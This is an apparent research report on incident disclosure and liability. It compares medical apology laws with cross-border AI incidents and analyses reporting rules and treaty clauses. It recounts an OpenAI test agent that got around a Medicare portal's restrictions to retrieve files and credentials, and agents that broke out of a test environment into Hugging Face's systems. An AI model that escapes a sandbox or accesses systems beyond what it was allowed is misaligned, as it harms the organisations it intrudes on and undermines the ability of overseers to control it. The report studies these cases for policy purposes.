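Apology laws provide the cleanest test of disclosure without an offer of payment. In thirty-nine American states and the District of Columbia, these laws keep a doctor's apology out of evidence in a malpractice trial, but they don't oblige the hospital to investigate or pay. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *“Sorry” Is Never Enough*, studied eight years of claims against 90 per cent of the country's doctors in one specialty. The laws had no substantial effect for doctors who regularly perform surgery, but for the others they raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment.

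McMichael et al. attribute the difference to what patients already know. Surgical patients are more likely to be aware of what can go wrong. Someone whose doctor missed a diagnosis may not suspect an error until the doctor apologises. The patient's lawyer can't quote the apology but can still request the medical records.

According to Relias Media's *Study: Apology Laws Don’t Reduce Malpractice Claims*, the researchers could not see which doctors had apologised, so they had to assume that the laws led to more apologies. Three-quarters of the doctors were surgeons, so the finding about non-surgeons rests on the remaining quarter. McMichael's *Insuring Apologies* (2021) found that apology laws raised malpractice premiums by 10 to 16 per cent. This supports the general conclusion but does not fit well with the earlier explanation, because general surgeons' premiums rose too.

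Most of the laws also protect only expressions of regret. They cover a doctor's "I'm sorry this happened" but usually not an added "I gave you the wrong dose." *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (2021) gives this as the likely reason the laws have failed. Wider protection might encourage doctors to be franker, but by McMichael's reasoning it would also leave claimants better informed.

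### Reconciling the findings

A patient who hears only an apology learns that there may be a claim but still has to sue for money to cover lost wages and medical bills. In a full programme, the patient also gets an explanation and, where the hospital accepts fault, an offer, often before anyone sues. In a 2025 experiment that Lesaca describes, a written apology made little difference to whether people would sue, while the severity of the physical and emotional harm mattered a good deal.

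Lower costs per claim can also offset a rise in the number of claims, so a hospital could save money even if Studdert and Mello are right about that rise. The average lawsuit cost Michigan about $406,000 before the programme and $228,000 after it. At those averages, the 10 claims in the example would cost $4.1 million and the 14 claims $3.2 million.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the number of claims in Michigan fell. The hospital's credibility, which an apology law can't create, may have mattered. Kachalia and colleagues think patients and their lawyers may have come to believe the hospital when it denied an error, because they had seen it admit others.

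Another explanation is that hospitals disclose selectively. If the hospital in the example spoke only to the 10 patients who were going to claim anyway, and persuaded half of them not to, it would face only 5 claims and its record would look excellent, but the other 90 patients would never learn of the errors. Michigan's study had no independent count of errors, so it can't rule this out. *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm*, a paper from hospitals that run these programmes, acknowledges that organisations apply them inconsistently and have no standard measures of how well they work. Some hospitals worry that measuring their performance would itself expose them to legal risk.

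The hospitals in these studies also volunteered, so, like the companies that disclosed violations under the EPA's audit policy, they might have improved anyway. Several of the people who evaluated Michigan's programme worked for the health system. One of them, Richard Boothman, is now paid to advise hospitals on such programmes, a financial interest he declared in a presentation (Boothman 2025). These ties don't justify rejecting the results, but they are a reason to give more weight to the comparisons with other hospitals.

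A programme could reduce a hospital's costs simply because patients accept too little. At Erlanger, 43 per cent of the cases in which the hospital explained a medical error ended with an apology alone, although 60 per cent of those patients had lawyers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals cut liability costs when staff apologizes for medical errors, study finds*. Some of them may have had small injuries and wanted only the truth. But 40 per cent had no lawyer to tell them what their claim was worth, and the hospital that had injured them also decided whether it had been at fault.

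### How far a state resembles a hospital

Like the state of origin in a cross-border accident, a hospital holds the facts. A patient under anaesthetic can't see what went wrong, and the records belong to the hospital. Concealment causes anger in both settings. According to MDedge's *Disclosing medical errors*, a lawyer who had represented both doctors and patients for over 25 years blamed much of his clients' dissatisfaction on doctors' attitudes and denials rather than on the negligence itself. Governments were also angry with Moscow after Chernobyl, but they had no court in which to sue.

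Patients can sue, and a hospital's offer appeals to both sides partly because a trial would be slow and expensive. A state that no court can reach would not avoid a trial or save legal costs by offering money. The payment would buy goodwill, which may be worth having, but none of the medical studies estimate its value.

Patients know which hospital treated them but may not know whether somebody made a mistake. People downstream of a hidden spill may not know that it happened, so they learn more from a warning than a patient learns from a doctor's admission. In the decision model, disclosure costs the state most when it greatly raises the chance that victims can prove their case. The contrast between surgeons and other doctors is consistent with this, since the laws did no measurable harm to the doctors whose patients already had some idea of the risks.

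States face far larger claims for cross-border harm than hospitals face for medical errors. Michigan faced about 39 lawsuits a year before its programme, and it could set money aside for them because the claims varied little from year to year. A hospital's admission to one patient invites one claim, but a government's warning may inform hundreds of thousands of people in several countries at once, and the government can't settle with them quietly one by one. Governments also usually have too few accidents to build the reputation that may have helped Michigan. The Rhine is one of the few places where small spills were regular enough that neighbouring governments could learn from experience whether to believe each other.

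A hospital and its insurer pay most of the bill for a doctor's error, while the doctor mostly fears for their reputation and career. A minister or a plant inspector is in much the same position, so Michigan's practice of settling in the institution's name is worth copying, even by a state that never intends to pay foreigners. Incident reports to Michigan's risk managers rose from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. The programme can't account for the whole increase, because reports had already risen sevenfold between 1998 and 2000, but linking reports to a policy of telling patients clearly didn't stop staff from reporting.

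The apology laws are evidence that a neighbour's promise not to quote a warning would do little to protect the government that sent it. Where these laws applied, non-surgeons became more likely to be sued, even though nobody could quote their apologies in court. Four US states, Massachusetts, Oregon, Iowa and Colorado, have laws that protect the whole conversation between doctor and patient after an error and allow for an offer of compensation, according to Relias Media's *Just Apologizing Not Enough for EDs to Reduce Malpractice Risk*. The equivalent between countries would be a protected exchange of information tied to an agreed way of paying compensation. It would be most realistic between neighbours that already let each other's citizens sue in their courts.

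Figures such as the 42 per cent fall in malpractice claims in Tennessee do not help a foreign ministry estimate how many farmers would sue over a radioactive cloud. The studies also measured how quickly hospitals closed claims, but not how quickly they told patients about errors. This omission matters more for governments than for hospitals, because a patient's injury has often already happened by the time anybody explains it, while a government's neighbours may still have time to shut their water intakes.

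## Does reporting an AI incident supply the proof that victims abroad would otherwise lack?

An injured patient knows which hospital treated her, but an organisation that an AI agent has broken into may not know about the break-in. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by visiting websites and running commands. In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this from OpenAI twelve weeks later.

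### What a foreign victim has to prove

A victim who wants compensation from an AI developer has to prove that an AI system acted, that it was the developer's, that it caused the loss and, unless liability is strict, that the developer was at fault. A government claiming against the developer's home state must also prove that this state failed in its due diligence. Most of the evidence is in different hands from the evidence about a reactor or a satellite:

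| What the victim must prove | Radioactive cloud or satellite debris | Intrusion by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What acted | Instruments and fragments show it | The victim's network records show the intrusion, but perhaps not whether a person or a program was behind it |
| Whose it was | Wind patterns, tracking data, markings | The developer's logs of what its agents did |
| It caused the loss | Measurements in the affected state | Logs on both sides |
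| Somebody was at fault | Often unnecessary under strict liability | The developer's records of training, model versions and safeguards |
| The state failed in its diligence | Licences and inspection reports | Its laws, and what its officials knew |

Sweden worked out without Soviet help that fallout was arriving from the east. Network records identify a source less reliably, because the address behind a request may belong to an intermediary. OpenAI's agents also collected data from another Australian body, the Institute of Health and Welfare, through third-party browsing and download services, according to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The institute's own records would presumably have shown the addresses of those services rather than OpenAI's.

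Another problem, which Tran raised, is that several companies may have contributed to one system. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* recounts another Australian case, in which a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. To decide whom to sue, that customer would need to know who made the model, who adapted and hosted it, and what the man had asked for.

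To prove fault, a victim needs even more of the developer's internal records. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that the company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, while the industry is still working out what reasonable care is. They would also need to know which version of the model acted. The model that entered the Medicare site was experimental and OpenAI never meant to release it, so nobody outside the company could test how it behaved.

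### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was training and evaluating this model without the full set of safeguards in its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. It got around the portal's restrictions, retrieved internal files and unpublished statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

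Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The minister responsible for the agency, Katy Gallagher, tabled them in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Times are Australian:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal. In the United States it is still 18 June. |
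| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident. |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline. |
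| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public. |

In its email, OpenAI's security team identified the intruder as an OpenAI model, outlined how it had got in, listed what it had read and offered "supporting evidence". This would give a claimant nearly the best possible proof of what carried out the intrusion and whose it was. Canada used Soviet statements about Cosmos 954 in much the same way, but it already had the satellite's debris as evidence.

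The email helped less to prove fault. OpenAI's team described the problem as a "security vulnerability", meaning a weakness in the agency's server. Although a company worried about claims would have reason to leave out why its own model had been probing the server, security researchers routinely report weaknesses in this form, and the inbox existed to receive such reports. OpenAI gave a fuller account, including the missing safeguards, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology published on 28 September, four days after Albanese's announcement.

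The two accounts also differ on a point that matters for damages. On 10 September OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that open other systems. In the apology, it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Before the apology, on 18 September, officials repeated OpenAI's mistake to the minister, Gallagher, saying there was no evidence of access to credentials, and rated the incident "low impact". That same day, Services Australia was checking its logs to make sure the model had done no more than OpenAI had reported. So the agency had kept its own evidence, but it needed the email to know where to look.

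### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed because "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. He said it had since learned to inform people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email, Information Age reported. The company had earlier attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

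The breach was hard to find. OpenAI came across it while searching the records of billions of training and evaluation runs, and by October it was using about 7,000 specialised chips, at more than US$500,000 a day, to review some 50 petabytes of data. It had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. But the scale of the search explains the delay in the eight weeks before 12 August better than the delay in the four weeks after, because by then the security team had recorded the incident and could have telephoned Canberra with a partial account. In early September, about a week before the email, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Altman may not have known about the breach.

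None of this proves that fear of liability caused the delay. Under the decision model, OpenAI would have stayed silent if it cared only about damages, because Australia had almost no chance of proving its case without the email. But OpenAI did report, and the damages were probably too small to influence it either way. If Australia lost A$1 million, for example, its whole claim would equal what OpenAI says it spends on its review in about a day and a half.

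A later incident casts some doubt on the theory that lawyers held up the email. OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. Australian politicians had by then begun to talk of legal consequences, which should have made a company afraid of claims more cautious. But OpenAI had also installed real-time monitoring, and it had less hope of keeping anything quiet with journalists and ministers watching. Its internal messages between 12 August and 10 September would be better evidence, particularly any legal advice or earlier drafts of the email. The documents tabled in November came from the Australian government's files.

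Those files show that the victim was slow too. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", but his own office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email arrived, partly because OpenAI had sent it to a public inbox. After the agency's staff found the email, they spent the following days confirming the weakness and briefing one another. Nobody told the AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser pointed out that people would ask when it had been informed.

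Services Australia also had reasons to keep the matter quiet for a while, although an affected state is usually assumed to want publicity. Australia had left an old website open to intrusion and failed to notice the intruder, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that investigators would examine that failure as well. On 18 September an employee in Gallagher's office noticed that OpenAI had disclosed six incidents elsewhere and wondered whether it would publicise this one. The agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, replied that he had just spoken to its chief lawyer, and later wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent.

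### A confession without a case

OpenAI had identified itself as the source of the intrusion, and Albanese promised in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences". According to Information Age, he sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, as ITPro notes, but it is less clear who commits the offence when a company sets a research task and its software breaks in to complete it. OpenAI says the intrusion was unintentional.

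By November the prospect of consequences had faded. HeadTopics reported that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, which does not show that no crime took place. The government's own rapid review might settle that question, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that only its recommendations have been released. The government accepted all of them, including one to consider a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was loaded.

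So the report gave Australia proof it would otherwise have lacked, but by November nobody had used it in court. The harm was minor, as Albanese said, and the Trail Smelter tribunal limited its rule to cases of serious consequence. The Medicare case is therefore a poor guide to what a company would do if its agent disabled a hospital abroad, because the company would have far more to lose by admitting it.

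The case also concerns the conduct of a company. No American official is known to have warned Australia, and Corfu Channel would have required the United States to give a warning only if its government knew of the danger. Fortune (2026) notes that no American legislation requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The case therefore bears on whether an operator will disclose an incident, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a government would pass on what the operator told it.

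### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report of August dates the attack to 11–13 July. This time the victim noticed, and it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Hugging Face could thus prove that somebody had broken in, but the other details came from the developer's side. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face's network records could not have shown most of this. According to Axios, more than a dozen American state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, which suggests that they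 expect to find the important evidence in the company's records.

Hugging Face's detection of the attack is weak evidence that victims generally notice, because it is a technology company and hundreds of agents attacked it over three days. The Medicare agent, by contrast, visited an ageing statistics site early one morning. Hugging Face's experience also doesn't show that OpenAI would have kept quiet without the disclosure on 16 July. After the attack, OpenAI began the search that uncovered the Medicare breach, so detection by one victim can help another. The attack raised no question of liability between states, because both companies are American.

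### How to make up for missing proof

Remedies that help a victim identify the developer affect the choice to report differently from remedies that help her prove fault. Suppose an intrusion does harm worth 100 if the developer reports it promptly and 300 if it does not, and the developer must pay for all of the harm if the victim wins. A report always identifies the developer. If the developer does not report, the victim has a 10 per cent chance of identifying it. Once she knows who the developer is, she has a 40 per cent chance of proving fault.

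| Rule | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 12 |
| Courts infer fault readily against any developer (80% chance) | 80 | 24 |
| Courts do so only against developers that kept silent | 40 | 24 |
| Kept and inspected logs raise the chance of identification to 30% | 40 | 36 |
| Both of the last two | 40 | 72 |

**Inferences from control.** The court in Corfu Channel allowed circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of its waters. Courts could extend that reasoning to AI developers, which have exclusive control of their logs. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light, without looking inside the AI system. The same seems true of an agent that breaks into a government server. But a court can draw this inference only about a developer the victim has already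 identified. If it draws the inference against developers that report as well as those that don't, it doubles the cost of reporting and widens the gap in the developer's costs from 28 to 56. Judges who want more reports should reserve the harshest inferences for defendants that did not report.

**Presumptions.** A legislature can go further and make the developer disprove a link, for example by presuming that an agent caused any damage found in a system it had entered. This would have mattered if someone else had also entered the Medicare portal that summer through the same weakness. Like an inference, a general presumption increases what a developer may have to pay if it reports an incident. A European Union directive on defective products, which applies from December 2026, avoids part of this problem by letting courts presume a defect when the maker fails to produce evidence they have ordered.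 The directive would not have helped Services Australia, because it compensates only individuals and covers only products that companies have put on the market or into service.

An American law lets federal courts order companies in the United States to produce documents for use in a foreign court, so an Australian claimant might obtain OpenAI's logs without suing in the United States. She would still have to know that OpenAI was the company to ask, which a report could reveal. Reporting also exposes the rest of a developer's files to such an order. Developers would also have a good reason to resist, since the logs may describe weaknesses that other victims have not yet repaired. A judge could address that concern by letting an expert read the logs in confidence.

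OpenAI found the June intrusion in August because it still had the logs. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have found nothing to report. Keeping logs voluntarily is therefore risky for a developer that fears claims, just as auditing is for a polluter. A legal duty to keep logs means developers can't lawfully delete them to avoid claims, but it makes silence riskier only if someone may later look at the logs, such as an inspector or an employee willing to speak up. The size of OpenAI's archive also suggests that small developers would need a cheaper version of the duty, perhaps one limited to records of what their agents did on other people's systems.

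Aviation offers a model for neutral investigation. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes leads the inquiry, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built may take part. The purpose is to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame. An equivalent for AI would let investigators from the affected state read a foreign developer's logs. Australia's rapid review was not neutral. Bot Mutiny lists Services Australia, whose own conduct was in question, among the bodies that carried it out.

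If courts could not use the investigators' findings, a developer would have less to fear from reporting, but victims would lose their best evidence. A compromise would let victims use the findings about what happened and whose agent did it, but not employees' statements about why. The developer would still be liable wherever liability is strict. Investigators cannot look into an intrusion that nobody has noticed, so this remedy helps most in cases like Hugging Face and least in cases like the Medicare portal.

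Judging by the table, neither better logs nor harsher inferences alone would have made reporting cheaper than staying silent. In this example, the two together do, because the victim becomes more likely both to find a developer that stays silent and to win in court against it.

### Must states already regulate AI?

Some lawyers argue that governments already have a duty to regulate AI developers, which would give an affected state a claim against the developer's home state. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) assume that the chance of AI causing human extinction is above zero, though scientists disagree on how high it is. They invoke the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing preventive measures when the harm may be irreversible.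 They argue that the right to life obliges states to act against such threats, so states must regulate AI development even if nobody can say how dangerous it is.

The argument depends heavily on the precautionary principle being law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that its exact legal scope is debated, and in 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. The right to life is better established, but governments disagree about whether they owe it to people abroad. The United Nations Human Rights Committee thinks that states must guard against foreseeable threats to life abroad from companies on their territory. The United States, where OpenAI is based, has long denied that the underlying treaty applies outside its borders. Even if the duty exists, it does not specify which rules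 would be enough, so a government could claim that any AI law satisfies it. A duty to prevent extinction would also not help an agency that lost only some passwords and statistics.

Corfu Channel offers a less ambitious argument, because a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used against others isn't limited to mines or smoke. Since July 2026 American officials have had public evidence that AI agents under test in their country can break into other people's systems. But this is much less than knowing about a particular intrusion in Canberra. Governments have also been reluctant to treat the duty as binding online. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts listed it among voluntary norms for cyberspace. The International Law Commission's prevention articles cover only physical consequences, so they might apply to an agent that shut down a power station but not to one that copied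 statistics.

Proving that the state was careless could be easier for an AI incident than for a chemical plant. Hungary would have needed Romania's inspection files to show what officials knew about the dam at Baia Mare, whereas anyone can read American legislation and see that it did not oblige OpenAI to tell Australia anything. Australia would find it harder to show that international law required such an obligation, and that it would have made a difference. A duty to report within days of discovery would have brought the warning forward by about four weeks. By 12 August the agent had already read the files, so the United States would owe compensation only for further harm done through the same gap in those four weeks, and nobody has reported any. Australia would also need a court that could hear the case, and the United States has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International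 Court of Justice since 1986.

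## What do current AI incident rules and proposals say about liability for those who report?

No American law required OpenAI to send its email about the Medicare portal, and none protected the company from having the email's contents used against it. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have adopted laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents. These laws specify what to report, to whom and how fast, but mostly leave open whether a victim can use the report in court.

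### Four reporting duties

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in medical devices, hiring or power grids. The EU has postponed its rules on these systems, so this duty will have little effect before December 2027. Article 55 already covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice specifies the deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

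| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in ways that make catastrophe more likely | Close to California's |
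| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | The same, and 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | National regulator where the incident happened | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Regulators must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | The same | Exempt from the public records law | Similar to California's |
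| Penalty for silence | Set by each member state | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Does a report count as an admission? | Not addressed | The code states that it does not | Not addressed | Not addressed |

California's law would probably not have covered the Medicare breach, because nobody was hurt and the law defines a "catastrophic" risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The European code's category of cybersecurity breaches fits better. If its five-day limit had applied from 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, the report would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Canberra. But the report would have gone to Brussels, and Article 78 of the AI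 Act lets European regulators share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two have a confidentiality arrangement. Even then, they are not obliged to share it. California may pass reports to the federal government, but its law does not mention foreign governments.

The code says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is the closest any of these rules comes to protecting a company that reports. This statement is in the preamble to a voluntary code, so a national judge hearing a compensation claim could ignore it. Even a judge who respected it could use the facts in the report as evidence. The AI Act separately offers a smaller benefit by requiring regulators to consider, when they set a fine over a high-risk system, whether the company itself told them of the violation. This can lower the fine but not what the company owes to victims.

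American companies have less protection. Under ordinary rules of evidence, a company's own statement is admissible against it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a journalist can't get one through a records request, but the exemption doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the company to give its copy to a victim who sues.

The United States has no federal reporting duty, and state duties could be struck down because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. Australia is still planning its rules, but its government has promised mandatory safety standards with criminal penalties. The government has also agreed to consider a failure-to-prevent offence. If parliament creates that offence without protecting those who report, a company in OpenAI's position that reported an incident would give prosecutors much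 of their case against it.

### The US–China channel

The only new arrangement for governments to warn each other is between the US and China, which are home to most of the leading AI developers. In Manhattan on 20 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal left out controls on chip exports. Trump and Xi Jinping approved it five days later at their summit in Washington.

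The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence. Item seven of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". Neither text defines an incident or mentions compensation. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

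The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent, in a New York speech on 10 November, described the US-China channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported him as saying that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, which makes the channel a means of self-reporting. EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

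Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi urged the two countries to guard together against AI's safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Trump said that minimal safeguards would be good. When asked what they would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

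The most specific result concerned weapons. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains this agreement. The agreement would not help a company or ministry decide whether to report a runaway agent.

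Nobody has publicly named the officials who would send and receive the alerts, but trade negotiators have led the talks. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the September session. It said the next session would be on 27 November and that the two sides were preparing it within their trade consultations. If trade negotiators also receive the alerts, a Chinese official has a reason to hesitate before sending one, apart from any concern about damages. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Four days later Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. A Chinese alert about a Chinese model would give US trade negotiators evidence for that argument.

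None of these public statements mentions liability. Perhaps neither government has thought about it, or both prefer not to address it. After Missouri won a $24 billion judgment against China over COVID-19, Chinese lawyers at least have reason to ask how an American court might use an alert.

Even rival states have agreed in the past on which incidents they must report to each other. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. That agreement had no rule on compensation either, but officials knew roughly when they had to notify the other side.

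### Stronger liability and protected reports

Pressure for stricter liability has grown in the United States during 2026. Model bills that appeared in July would make AI developers strictly liable for harm their systems cause, and the state attorneys general's request to OpenAI over Hugging Face is another sign of this pressure. In 2025, by contrast, the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have helped victims obtain a developer's records and let courts presume that the developer's fault had caused the harm.

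The effect of strict liability on reporting depends on how likely a silent developer is to be identified. In the previous section's example, reporting cost the developer 40 on average and silence cost 12, so it saved 28 by keeping quiet. If fault did not have to be proved, the developer would pay for all 100 of the harm after a report. After silence, it would have a one in ten chance of paying for 300 of harm, or 30 on average, so keeping quiet would save it 70. If inspected logs raised the chance of identification to 30 per cent, silence would cost 90 on average, and if the chance rose above one in three, reporting would cost less than silence. A legislature that adopts strict liability without a way to find silent developers should therefore expect fewer voluntary reports like OpenAI's.

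Strict liability can still be justified, because its main purpose is to make developers careful before harm occurs. The American law professor Gabriel Weil made the best-known case for it in 2024. He argued that developers keep the profits from a risky system while other people bear much of the danger, and that victims will seldom be able to show which precaution a developer neglected. The worst disasters would also bankrupt the developer, so the threat of having to pay for them deters too little. Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages when a system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic.

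Weil's rule is an ingenious answer to the bankruptcy problem, but it could discourage reporting. A developer can hide a near-catastrophe that did little damage, yet this is the kind of incident other developers most need to hear about. Under the rule, reporting it would expose the developer to punitive damages. Weil could reply that only developers that stayed silent should pay them, which would keep most of the deterrent.

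Sceptics of tort law as a safety tool object that it works slowly and leaves judges and juries to set the standard of care case by case, after the damage is done. They also worry that engineers who expect a court to read their messages will write less down, and that lawyers will check every account of an incident before a company releases it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the White House, proposed in 2025 that developers who submit to approved private standards bodies be protected from claims over what their customers do with the models. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year would protect developers of AI tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals if they published how the models work and where they fail. Both proposals would reward general openness about a product, but neither sets out how telling a particular victim about an incident would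 affect the developer's liability.

Two existing laws on cyberattacks protect the report itself. Under a 2022 American law on critical infrastructure, nobody may use a company's report of an attack as evidence or obtain it in a lawsuit, and regulators may not base enforcement on it. These protections also cover drafts written solely to prepare the report, but the company's logs and ordinary records stay available to claimants. Australia's Cyber Security Act of 2024 requires businesses to report ransom payments within 72 hours, and courts generally cannot admit those reports as evidence against the business.

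Both rules mostly protect organisations that someone else attacked, so the protection does little harm to outsiders. A legislature could easily copy either rule into an AI law, but protecting a developer whose own agent broke into a hospital would weaken the hospital's claim against that developer. The legislature would have to decide that getting an earlier warning justifies this.

### Five clauses and one hospital group

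An agreement between governments could combine these ideas. Suppose an AI agent that a Californian company is testing gets into an Ontario hospital group's computers and alters medication records. The company finds this in its logs three days later. If the hospitals learn of it then, they restore their backups and the incident costs them $20 million. Otherwise, they discover the errors weeks later, after patients have taken the wrong doses, and the cost is $60 million.

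California's current law may not require a report on day three, because the trigger is an injury and nobody has been injured yet. Once somebody is injured, the report goes to the California government. The company may call the Ontario government voluntarily, as OpenAI eventually emailed the Australian government. If American officials hear of the danger, Corfu Channel suggests that they must pass on a warning, provided the rule covers intrusions of this kind.

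Assume that the US government does hear of it, and that it had earlier ignored a complaint about the company's test environment. Canada has a 10 per cent chance of tracing the agent without a warning. Once it knows the source, it has a 50 per cent chance of proving that the United States failed in its due diligence. Assume too that the two governments have agreed to arbitrate such claims, which is asking a lot. The table adds the clauses one at a time and shows what the US government can expect to pay:

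| Terms in force | Warning ($ million) | Silence ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No special terms | 10 | 3 |
| A notice is not an admission | 9 | 3 |
| Canada also may not use the notice as evidence | 6 | 3 |
| The US government also owes triple if it stayed silent | 6 | 9 |
| The developer also pays the first $15 million | 1.5 | 6.75 |

The first clause cuts Canada's chance of proving its case after a warning to 45 per cent, and the second cuts it further, to 30 per cent. These figures are guesses, meant only to show the rough scale.

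**No admission by notifying.** A one-sentence clause could state that a notice does not concede fault or responsibility. Canada would give up almost nothing by accepting it, so it is the easiest clause to agree on, but for the same reason it adds little to the US government's incentive to notify. Canada could still quote the facts in the notice. A government could abuse the clause by sending a falsely reassuring account, knowing that nobody could hold it to what it said. The protection should therefore lapse if the sender knew that a statement was untrue, as American use immunity does for oil spills.

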